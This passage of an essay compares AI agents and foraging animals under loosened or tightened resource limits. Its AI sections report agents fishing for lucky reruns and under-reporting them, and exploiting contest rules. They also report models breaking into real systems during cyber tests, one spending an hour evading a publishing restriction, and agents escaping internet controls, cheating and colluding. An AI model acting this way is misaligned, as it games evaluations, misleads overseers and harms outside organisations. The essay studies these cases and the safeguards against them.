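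The length of a test can also affect which model looks best. Bespoke Labs ran agents on 29 research tasks for 24 hours and found that the rankings changed with the time allowed. Prime Intellect tested 18 models in runs of up to eight days on eight graphics processors, while OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar problem used one processor for less than a day. Prime Intellect's longest runs therefore used at least 64 times as much processor time, so the two tests could easily produce different results for the same model.

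METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests replacing the single budget with a curve of performance against spending, and drawing the same curve for people (METR, 2026). The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which the money would be better spent on people. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Suppose an agent finds a 3% improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more. People would need about $7,500 to match it, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon.

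A much larger allowance also lets an agent do things that a small one would rule out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for the extra time its own method took, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

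After failing to find a better method, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which allowed a useless method to look good by luck. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its own.

Reruns can inflate a method's score substantially. If scores vary randomly by about one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. An agent with only enough processor time for one run couldn't do this, so the reruns are a plausible case of overreach. However, Epoch AI tested only one budget, and an agent with less might have found another way to flatter its results. As research, the reruns also wasted processor time.

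*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports the same habit in another contest, where Claude Fable 5 found real ways to speed up the training of an image classifier but mixed them with changes that exploited the rules, sometimes knowingly. People had to regrade its work to find the true gain. Bespoke Labs guards against a related problem by showing agents one set of scores and measuring them on a hidden set.

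Poor handling of the budget is part of the problem. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues blame several failings, including weak awareness of resources, poor backtracking and uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. These failings involve judgment about as much as thrift, so a running count of the budget would probably not have saved the projects.

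### Making tokens cheaper and jobs scarcer

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, describe a simulation that moves the limits in both directions. Five small language models live through 30 days and earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, which pay 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Agents that answer the same job correctly share the reward. Writing anything costs energy, and a model with none left stops until another gives it some. The cost of a call is

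*C* = 0.015 × *T* × *S*^*α*

where *T* is the number of tokens, *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *α* sets how much more a larger model pays. At the usual *α* of 0.5, a thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. In a cheaper variant, *α* is zero and every model pays 15. Some runs told the agents to maximise their own energy and others told them to maximise the group's.

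Halving the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day had mixed effects. The two larger models, which usually ran out of energy anyway, survived for fewer days on average. When the agents were working for the group, however, two of the smaller models earned more for each unit they spent. One rose from 0.91 units to 1.27, and the other from 0.86 to 1.28. Both tried more hard jobs, got more of them right and spent less energy deciding what to do. Hansen and colleagues suggest cautiously that the shorter list made good jobs easier to spot. That caution is warranted because each figure averages only five runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

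In the variant where each token used less energy, no model ran out, so nobody needed reviving and the agents sensibly stopped donating. Agents also chose the same job more often. These clashes rose from about 13 to 19 per run when agents worked for themselves and from 9 to 20 when they worked for the group. Hansen and colleagues suspect that avoiding clashes matters less to agents with energy to spare. Part of the rise occurred because all five agents stayed active to the end.

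The price per token seems to have had little effect on how much the models wrote, although their instructions stated it. In the runs where agents worked for themselves, the price halved for the smallest models and fell by two-thirds for the largest, yet each model's daily output stayed within about 6% of its earlier level. These output figures are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the energy each model spent by its price per token. The simulation didn't test whether more thought would have earned more, so we don't know whether this was underuse.

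Removing the daily discussion between agents also left them with more energy, but the share of hard jobs they attempted when they worked for themselves fell from 38% to 20%. Hansen and colleagues note that the agents didn't use their new safety margin to take bigger risks. However, the agents had also gotten recommendations from the discussion, and losing those could have made them more cautious regardless of how much energy they had.

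Each run of the simulation kept the same rules throughout, so no agent experienced a change. The agents remember their previous ten days, so doubling the number of jobs halfway through a run would show whether caution learned when jobs were scarce persists after they become more plentiful.

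## Observations of deployed agents

Developers who run agents on real work often change the agents' limits, and some publish what they notice. Their reports cover more capable models and longer jobs than most experiments so far. But companies usually write them about their own products and seldom include a comparison group, so the reports are better evidence that a behaviour occurs than of why it occurs.

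### A model that hurried for no reason

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin, its AI software engineer, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025) reported in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* gains of 18% in planning and 12% in Cognition's end-to-end tests.

On long tasks, though, the model rushed, took shortcuts and left work unfinished as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, even when it had room left. Developers call this context anxiety. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, even though its estimates were precise and confident.

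Cognition's remedy was to enable a million-token context window but cap its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, although it could use no more text than before. After 150,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window has 25% of its space left, compared with 85% for a million-token window. Even at Cognition's cap, 800,000 tokens still appeared to remain.

The model probably rushed because of its own estimate of its limit. If long conversations had confused it, it should have kept rushing at 150,000 tokens whatever the size of the window. However, Cognition's fix is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the company was trying to get a product working.

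Anthropic's engineers saw the same habit when they built a harness for coding jobs that last several hours. Anthropic describes two ways of dealing with a full context window. Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff note describing the state of the work and the next steps. For Sonnet 4.5, compaction wasn't enough to correct the habit, but resets were. Resets made the harness slower and more complicated, used extra tokens, and left the fresh agent heavily dependent on the quality of the note.

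Compaction's failure is a little strange, since it also frees up room. Anthropic says only that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. Perhaps the summary of a long conversation was itself a sign that space had run short. Resets also help with a separate problem: models lose track of long tasks as the window fills. The success of resets is therefore weaker evidence about context anxiety than the success of Cognition's fix, which did not change the amount of text.

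### Possible causes of context anxiety

Anthropic doesn't name a cause, so the explanations have to compete on how well they fit the behaviour.

Hard limits in training could explain why Sonnet 4.5 hurried. Setlur and colleagues' 4,000-token model learned to stop early under a tight cap, and Sonnet 4.5 might have done the same. But Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour when only the apparent window changed, which a fixed habit of finishing by a certain length wouldn't explain. If training limits are the cause, it must have learned to hurry whenever it seemed to be near a limit, and then estimated wrongly how near it was.

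Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, offers a more specific explanation. The model summarised aggressively near the end of its context window and kept its thoughts and observations in files. Kellogg, an outside commentator, guessed from this that Anthropic had trained it to work the way Claude Code does. That would explain the summaries and the files rather well, but not the wrong estimates.

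Another possibility is that a displayed token count makes a model hurry. But an accurate count should have prevented the underestimates, unless the model misread it or extrapolated badly from an old one. In the Budget Tracker tests, models also scored better when shown a count of their remaining tool calls.

The model may also have imitated people, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who rush as a deadline approaches. But Claude Opus 4.5 presumably learned from similar text and largely lacked the problem. Imitation alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the rushing, although later training could have suppressed it in one model and not the other.

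The reports best fit a model that had learned to respond to a perceived limit but misjudged where that limit was. If so, the behaviour was underuse, and it was carry-over only if the model learned that response from tight limits in training. Anthropic could test for this by training copies of one model with different context windows, with and without a displayed count, and then giving them all the same large window.

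Anthropic's descriptions of the improvement differ slightly. Its account of the coding harness says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" context anxiety, while *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was "gone". Clear reports of context anxiety in 2026 models are hard to find. *Working at the frontier* says Cognition now trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, but it is a customer story on Anthropic's own website, so it is unlikely to say much about faults.

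### Limits left behind in the harness

Anthropic's engineers built memory resets into the harness for Sonnet 4.5 because the model hurried its work. When they switched to Opus 4.5, the hurrying stopped but the harness kept clearing the model's memory, so the resets became "dead weight". A response to an old limit can therefore remain in the software around a model after the model has changed.

Anthropic says that every part of a harness depends on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. Finding the outdated parts takes some work. The harness in this case had a planner that turned a short request into a detailed specification, a generator that wrote the program in short sprints, and an evaluator that tested the result. With Opus 4.5, it cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. But when each built a tool for making video games,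 the single agent's tool produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the harness's tool produced a playable one.

When the engineer in charge later cut the harness back drastically, the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the sprints. The evaluator still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, but on easier ones it only added overhead. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. Each part's shadow price was positive on some tasks and zero on others.

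Instructions can also become outdated. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its more advanced models.

Harness changes can also make a model seem worse. In spring 2026 some users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software. One altered the default reasoning effort, another accidentally dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added an instruction to be less wordy. Developers who used the model without that software saw no problem. Someone watching only Claude Code could easily have blamed the model for cutting corners.

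Some old limits are still useful. Claude Code now offers to compact a conversation at 400,000 tokens, even for models with a million-token window. *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (Spletzer, 2026) welcomes this and compares it to a ship's load line, which sits well below the top of the hull. Spletzer still tries to stay under 200,000 tokens, the maximum for earlier models.

This preference isn't simple attachment to the old window size, though it might look like carry-over in a person. Spletzer sometimes found the old window cramped and had wished for about 300,000 tokens. If models do lose track of long tasks as the window fills, leaving most of it empty may well be sensible. One user's preference can't settle what the threshold should be, but running the same jobs at several thresholds could.

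### When the gate was open by mistake

Context anxiety wasted resources but did little other damage. More seriously, several developers disclosed in 2026 that models had used access they weren't meant to have. Most of these incidents happened during testing, not on customers' systems.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were supposed to attack made-up targets, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

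Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that Claude's instructions described a closed simulation with no internet access, and that Claude initially took what it found for part of the exercise. The models had been through their usual safety training, according to Anthropic, but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany the public versions.

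These incidents are close to a pure case of overreach from a loosened limit. The task and the model's apparent aim stayed the same, but behaviour that was harmless inside the simulation became harmful once the connection was open. As with context anxiety, the model was wrong about its limits, but here the mistake hurt other people. Better information about the environment might have prevented it. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a tiny proportion, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves with an open connection, because most of the runs presumably didn't have one.

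OpenAI disclosed a similar case, also in tests run by Irregular. Its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the name of one fictional target happened to belong to a real website. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta has reported models reaching real organisations during evaluations.

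### When the model got past the fence

In other incidents, the agent had to get around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and reported back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour getting around a restriction to publish results that the user had told it to post only inside the company.

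Time clearly mattered, since a model with a half-hour limit couldn't have spent an hour on the problem. But OpenAI says earlier models gave up on the same step because they were less persistent, so a longer limit alone wouldn't have produced the same result. The model also had conflicting instructions, because the benchmark it was working on told entrants to publish their results. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, an ordinary weakness that short runs don't reveal.

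The most serious disclosure concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several causes. The agents tried to cheat by finding answers online, and they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately communicated and took on one another's goals. OpenAI also had not applied the safeguards it uses for public models.

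Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

This resembles the survival model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which an agent with little to lose prefers a gamble. An agent that scores zero whether it stops politely or gets caught has no score-based reason to stop politely. OpenAI's remedy also resembles the one their model recommends. The company now trains models with rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which makes the harmless option more attractive. The comparison fits less well for some agents, which kept going for days after they had the answer because they wrongly thought the scoring program required more.

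OpenAI also found that some agents took bigger risks as they used more reasoning effort. The difficulty of the tasks could explain both the effort and the risks, because agents tend to reason longest on tasks they can't solve. Giving agents different budgets for the same impossible tasks would help show whether a larger budget itself causes overreach.

There is better evidence that missing safeguards mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting these tasks. Using the instructions and harness of the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Some of that reduction may come from clearer instructions, because a harness changes what a model reads as well as what it can do.

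The timing counts against loosened limits as the main explanation. In May and June, while OpenAI was still training new research models, agents were already getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident, attempts to probe outside the task became more common, and training reinforced them. OpenAI suspects the unauthorised communication began as a habit from tasks where agents were allowed to work together. So the model learned at least some of the bad behaviour in training, rather than learning good behaviour under tight limits and losing it when they loosened.

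*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues more generally that training a model to complete tasks can teach it to treat anything in its way, including a safety barrier, as an obstacle to get past. The article cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, in 8% to 14% of runs. The institute considers those figures a lower bound. If cheating is that common under ordinary test conditions, unusual access can't be the only cause.

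A limit can stop working because someone removes it, as happened by accident in the Irregular tests, or because the agent becomes capable enough to get past it. In the second case, nobody decides to loosen anything, and a limit that held earlier models may give a false impression of how the next one will behave. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, read what the others were doing, judged it wrong and refused to take part.

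### Widening access in stages

Developers can still choose how quickly they loosen the limits under their control. OpenAI does so in the three stages described in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, staff use and public release. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

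During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. A research model may not have finished its safety training, and it may take huge numbers of actions that no person sees individually. It may also have more computation than any customer would give it. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A model gains access in later stages, but some of its other resources may be greatest during research.

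When OpenAI's staff start using a model, it suddenly gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and computer systems, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before then, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would have behaved. Staff who use the coding agent normally have to run an automatic reviewer, which refers risky-looking actions back to them.

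Public release exposes a model to many more kinds of users and tasks, including users who want it to do harm. OpenAI runs further tests before release, with outside testers for its most capable models, and looks for patterns of misuse across accounts afterwards.

The long-running model best illustrates how such caution can help. Limited use by staff exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When the company replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since, but that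 is a short trial, and the company was assessing its own work.

Isolation during research isn't perfect either. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that same week, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal.

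Staged access is like the rising step limits that Shen and colleagues used in training, except that their agent kept learning as its limit rose. A finished model has frozen weights, so its developers see how it behaves at each new stage, but it learns nothing lasting unless they train it again on what they found. The reviews also end at release. After that, users keep loosening limits, as experienced Claude Code users do with automatic approval, and decide for themselves when the agent is ready.

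## Animals moved from poor to rich conditions

An animal that moves somewhere richer keeps learning after it arrives, whereas a finished language model learns nothing lasting from looser limits. Biologists can also use simple foraging models to work out the best behaviour in both poor and rich conditions, and so estimate how much an animal loses by keeping an old habit. This is seldom possible for a coding agent. However, most of their experiments compare animals in poor and rich surroundings, and only a few move the same animal from one to the other.

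### What to eat when food is plentiful

Suppose a bird hunts caterpillars and beetles. A caterpillar gives it 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to eat, while a beetle gives only 3 units and takes 3 minutes to crack open. If the bird meets λ caterpillars per minute of searching and eats nothing else, its average intake per minute is

10λ / (1 + 2λ)

Suppose the bird also meets a beetle every two minutes of searching. A beetle yields 1 unit per minute of eating, so the bird should eat beetles only if caterpillars alone would give it less than 1 unit a minute, which happens when λ is below 0.125.

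| Caterpillars met per minute | Intake from caterpillars alone | Intake from eating both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (poor wood) | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 (rich wood) | 2.50 | 1.86 |

A bird that learned to eat everything in the poor wood, and still does so in the rich one, gets about a quarter less than it could. An observer might not notice the mistake, because the bird's intake has still more than doubled. The opposite mistake, turning down beetles in the poor wood, is worse because the bird would lose about 41% of its possible intake.

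In the rich wood, the bird's old habit of eating beetles wastes time, even though it avoids passing up food. In the poor wood, the bird gains 0.77 units a minute, so it gives up about 2.3 units during the three minutes it spends on a beetle and gets 3 in return. In the rich wood, it gives up 7.5 units for the same 3. More food has raised the shadow price of time, much as extra keys made chests the bottleneck in the maze game. Extra beetles don't help a bird in the rich wood, however many there are, because the best policy is to ignore them.

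### How long to stay in one place

A bird uses up the berries on a bush as it eats, so it also has to decide when to move on. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the bird should leave when its rate of gain falls to the average for the whole habitat. Researchers later applied the theorem to game-playing agents.

Suppose a bird that stays *t* minutes at a bush gets a share *t*/(*t* + 4) of the berries. It gets half of them in 4 minutes and two-thirds in 8. If bushes are *T* minutes apart, its average intake is

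[*t* / (*t* + 4)] / (*t* + *T*)

which is highest when *t* is the square root of 4*T*.

| Travel time | Best stay | Intake if it stays 2 minutes | Intake if it stays 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 0.111 | 0.074 |

A bird that learned to stay 8 minutes at each bush where bushes were far apart loses a third of its possible intake where they are close together, because it picks each bush nearly clean while full ones are a minute away. A bird that moves the other way and keeps its short stays also loses a third. In the tool-call example, carrying extravagant habits into scarcity did far more harm than carrying thrifty habits into plenty, so which mistake is worse, if either, evidently depends on the problem.

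### Animals that stay too long

Real animals usually adjust in the right direction. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, found good support for the theorem's broad predictions, such as animals preferring richer patches, but poor support for its numerical predictions. Animals' behaviour differed from the predicted optimum in 23 of the 26 studies that compared them, and in 19 of those 23, the animals mostly stayed in patches too long. Bluegill, a freshwater fish, overstayed by an average of 4% to 157%.

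Staying too long in a patch looks like the habit of a forager that expects the next patch to be far away or poor. If that were the explanation, animals should overstay more in rich surroundings than in poor ones. The studies that Nonacs collected had mixed results. Armadillos and guinea pigs stayed too long in 10 of 21 trials in the better environment and only 5 of 21 in the poorer one, and downy woodpeckers wasted more effort on empty patches in richer surroundings. But pigeons overstayed more in poorer surroundings. Blue jays also stayed too long in empty patches, even more so after a meal, which suggests that they weren't underestimating how much food there was.

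Another explanation is that the theorem omits factors that matter to an animal, such as predators. In a simulation by Nonacs, a forager entering a new patch has a 10% chance of meeting a predator in its first time step. The risk falls below 2% by the tenth step, since a predator would probably have struck already. Each trip between patches adds a 5% chance of death. Under the best strategy, which also depends on the animal's reserves, the forager consistently stays in patches longer than the theorem predicts.

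So most overstaying probably isn't carry-over, or at least can be explained without it. The simulated foragers trained by reinforcement learning also stayed too long until researchers allowed for discounting. In both cases, the forager seemed to be maximising something slightly different from what the observer assumed. Nonacs did not check the assumptions and calculations behind each study, so some of the errors may be the researchers' own.

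Environmental richness also affects choices about risk. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes rats that could forage in steady patches or in risky ones with the same average reward. The rats spent less time in the risky patches when travel between patches was short, but about the same time in both when it was long.

### How quickly starlings adjust

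The classic models describe efficient foraging, but as Eliassen (2009) points out, they often don't explain how an animal comes to forage efficiently. To find out, researchers have to change the conditions and watch how the animal responds.

Captive starlings are convenient for this because "travel" can be a set number of flights between two perches. After the flights, the bird hops on another perch to earn crumbs from a feeder. Each crumb takes more hops than the last, which simulates a patch of food running out. The bird can return to the travel perches at any time, and completing the flights again resets the feeder.

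In *Starlings (Sturnus vulgaris) Exploiting Patches*, Cuthill (1994) switched birds in the laboratory between two environments with different travel times. While foraging actively, the birds took very nearly the number of items per visit that maximizes intake. After each switch, they needed about six rounds of travelling and feeding to settle into their new behaviour.

This carry-over is measurable but very small. In the berry example, a bird that stayed 8 minutes at each of its first six bushes in the rich wood would lose a third of its intake for 54 minutes. A real starling should lose less if it adjusts gradually over those six visits. However, the birds didn't adjust any faster when the same change was repeated. An animal that had learned to recognise the two environments could have switched after a trip or two.

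In an earlier experiment, reported in *Starlings exploiting patches*, Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990) randomly set the length of each trip to either 5 or 60 flights. The length of the last trip did not predict the next, so the best policy was to take the same number of items every time. The six birds instead took consistently more after a long trip, as though they had just arrived somewhere poorer. Trips before the last one made no difference.

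A short memory helps an animal that moves from scarcity to plenty forget the scarcity quickly, but it also leads the animal to mistake ordinary luck for a change in the world. The two experiments suggest different memory lengths. Only the last trip mattered in the first, while the birds in the second took six rounds to adjust, which required them to remember more than one. Either way, because starlings can still learn, they are much better placed to adjust to richer conditions than the early-stopping language models.

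### Taking chances when hungry

Scarcity can change how an animal treats risk as well as how hard it works for food. A small bird in winter has to build up enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it can choose between two feeding sites with the same average return, one steady and one variable. According to the energy-budget rule, it should choose the variable site if

*x*₀ + *gτ* < *x*ₛ

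where *x*₀ is its present energy, *g* is its average gain per hour, *τ* is the number of hours left and *x*ₛ is what it needs to survive. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain that the rule also holds when the bird can choose again during the day, as long as it uses its current reserves and remaining time.

For example, suppose a bird has 40 units with five hours left and needs 100 to survive the night. In a poor wood where it gains 10 units an hour on average, it can expect to finish with 90. If the final totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 at the steady site and 20 at the variable one, the bird has about a 2% chance of surviving if it chooses the steady site and a 31% chance if it chooses the variable one. In a rich wood where it gains 16 units an hour on average, it can expect to finish with 120. It is then almost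 certain to survive at the steady site but has a 16% chance of dying at the variable one.

A gambling habit would therefore be one of the most harmful things to carry from scarcity into plenty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found much the same switch in their survival model, where an agent gambles when it is close to ruin and short of time, but not when it is well funded.

The first test supported the rule. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, a choice between a steady feeder and a variable one that gave the same amount of food on average. The juncos preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy coming in and the variable one when they didn't.

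Later tests gave the prediction much less support. According to Houston and Rosenström, Kacelnik and El Mouden's 2013 count showed that only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch when researchers changed the animals' energy budget. Some results were the opposite of the prediction. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice had no preference between a safe lever and a risky one that delivered sugar solution, but mice deprived of food or water became distinctly cautious.

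Some of the evidence against the rule can be explained away. A hungry laboratory mouse may be in no danger of starving by morning, in which case the rule doesn't predict that it will gamble. Houston and Rosenström also note that an experimenter's "predicted switch" may not account for the conditions the species evolved in. But they point out that monkeys and rats often switch from a variable option to a safe one after a disappointing result, which is harder to explain away. A disappointing result only worsens the animal's position, so under the rule it should never cause a switch to the safe option.

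Other factors clearly affect risk-taking. Houston and Rosenström mention Siberian jays, whose preference depends on social status. Breeding birds preferred the variable option, and unrelated subordinates preferred the steady one. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes support for the energy-budget rule as weak and considers the bird's biological age. The rule alone therefore can't reliably predict how a particular hungry animal will treat risk once it has enough to eat.

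### Running faster for a bigger reward

In 1942 the psychologist Leo Crespi reported an experiment in which he changed the amount of food that rats received for running down an alley. Rats that moved from a small reward to a larger one ran faster than rats that had always received the larger reward, and rats that moved to a smaller reward ran more slowly than those that had always received it. Psychologists call these positive and negative contrast effects.

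Of the two effects, researchers disputed only the overshoot after an increase in reward. Comparison rats, which received the large reward throughout, may already run about as fast as they can, leaving little room for rats switched to it to run faster. An apparent overshoot could also arise if the comparison rats hadn't finished learning. Reviewers in the late 1960s doubted that the effect was reliable, but by the early 1980s experimenters had produced it often enough, particularly with longer alleys and sweet drinks, to change the general opinion.

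Experiments with drinks avoid the limit on an animal's speed because researchers can count licks instead. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, mice switched from a 4% sugar solution to a 32% one licked in longer bursts than mice that had received the 32% solution all along. The effect appeared whether experimenters had picked the mice up by the tail, which mice dislike, or in a tunnel.

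The animals with a poor past put in more effort than those with a rich one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if behavior simply carried over, since a rat used to one crumb should then keep running at its old pace, at least for a while.

McNamara, Fawcett and Houston offered an explanation in 2013, which the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* summarises. In their model, an animal doesn't know how its surroundings will change, so it uses the past to predict the future. If an animal is used to plenty and food suddenly becomes scarce, it expects the shortage to be brief and rests until things improve. An animal that has only known scarcity has no reason to expect better, so it has to keep working. This difference is negative contrast. The model also produces positive contrast, in which an animal from a poor place that meets sudden abundance works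 harder than one that has always lived well.

To see the logic of the positive effect, suppose a mouse needs to forage on only one of the next two days, and going out is tiring and dangerous. It can wait if it expects tomorrow to be as good as today, but it should go now if it thinks today's abundance will probably be gone by morning.

On this account, the animal still believes that good conditions may not last, so it makes sense for it to work hard while they do. The extra effort is justified if the good conditions end and unnecessary if they are permanent, in which case an animal that learns should relax as the good days accumulate. The grandmother's tins present the same difficulty, but here the model at least identifies what to measure, which is how often good conditions lasted in the animal's past. It does not prove that rats reason this way or that selection produced the effect for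 this purpose. The University of Bristol reports a close match with Crespi-style results, but those results were already well known when the researchers built the model.

### Starlings that grew up hungry

Crespi's rats were responding to recent experience. Hardship early in life might have more lasting effects, because an animal can't easily rebuild the body and brain it develops while growing. The best evidence comes from starlings, since researchers can control how they live as chicks and then keep them all in the same conditions as adults. These experiments come close to testing loosened constraints directly, and they include a comparison group that faced less hardship from the start.

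Bloxham, Bateson and colleagues (2014), in *The memory of hunger*, placed sibling birds in nests with either high or low competition for food. As adults, the two groups were the same size and weight and lived in the same surroundings. The researchers then offered them mealworms injected with quinine, which is bitter and mildly toxic. Birds ate more of these mealworms when their regular diet was poor. Birds from the high-competition nests also ate more of them than their siblings did.

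No current shortage explained the difference between the adult birds, so this is a good case of carry-over. It is less certain whether the behavior is a mistake, because a bad start may do hidden harm that makes the extra food worth the toxin, even for an adult of the same body weight.

*Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings* examines contrafreeloading, the habit many animals have of working for food while identical food lies free beside them. This wastes energy if the free food is going to last, but if it might run out, the animal learns something useful about where else it could eat. Starlings that had a hard start in life searched more as adults. The paper also cites evidence that rats whose mothers had been underfed were still overeating long after weaning.

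Early scarcity can change behaviour in ways that a test with only easy food might miss. In *Early-life begging effort reduces adult body mass but strengthens behavioural defence*, Dunn, Andrews and colleagues (2018) hand-reared starlings and made some of them beg more for their food. Those birds stayed lighter for two years. They also worked harder than the others to keep up their intake when the researchers raised the amount of work needed for each item of food. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a bird with little fat has to make up for it by working when food is hard to get.

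The effect of early underfeeding on weight can fade. *Dissociating the effects of alternative early-life feeding schedules* compares birds that had less food as chicks with birds that had plenty, and birds that begged more with birds that begged less. All of them had the same feeding regime from day 15. The paper reports that the underfed birds still differed in weight from the well-fed birds at day 56, but not at 9 to 12 months. The birds that had begged more were still lighter at that age.

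An earlier group showed the opposite pattern, which further complicates any simple theory. Chicks that had been smaller than their nestmates grew into adults that were relatively heavy for their skeletons. The researchers say they have no explanation, and that the literature on rats and mice is no more consistent about adult weight. *Effects of early life adversity and sex on dominance in European starlings* (Bedford, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) found that neither a shortage of food nor extra begging in the nest affected which adults won contests over food, although the winners were very consistent over three weeks.

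Early hardship also takes several forms, which the word "scarcity" obscures. A chick can get too little food, spend too much energy begging for it or lose out to bigger siblings, and these experiences seem to have different lasting effects. A cap on a language model's tokens and a shortage of passwords would probably differ in their effects too.

### Old scarcity in a whole species

An individual can't unlearn behavior that evolved by natural selection, so a species that evolved in poor conditions might behave as if conditions were still poor. This is very hard to show because researchers usually compare species, which also differ in many other ways.

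Houston and Rosenström describe how such comparisons can go wrong. One group of researchers argued that chimpanzees probably face uncertain food supplies in the wild and should therefore be fonder of gambles than bonobos, and chimpanzees did prefer the variable option. Another group argued that lemurs should avoid gambles because they come from Madagascar, where conditions are harsh and unpredictable. Lemurs did avoid them, and some kept choosing the steady option even when the variable one yielded twice as much on average. Both predictions were correct, but the two groups had drawn opposite conclusions from similar premises.

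Houston and Rosenström expect unpredictable surroundings to favour ways of coping, such as using less energy or hoarding food, with no particular taste for risk. Selective breeding is a clearer example than evolution in the wild, because people know what they selected for. Farmers have bred broiler chickens to turn feed into meat efficiently. Broilers do less unnecessary work for food than laying hens or red junglefowl, their wild ancestor, and some researchers think this saves energy for rapid growth. If they are right, the junglefowl's habit of working for food it could get freely can weaken over generations once selection stops favouring it, but not within one hen's life.

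### Fat as insurance

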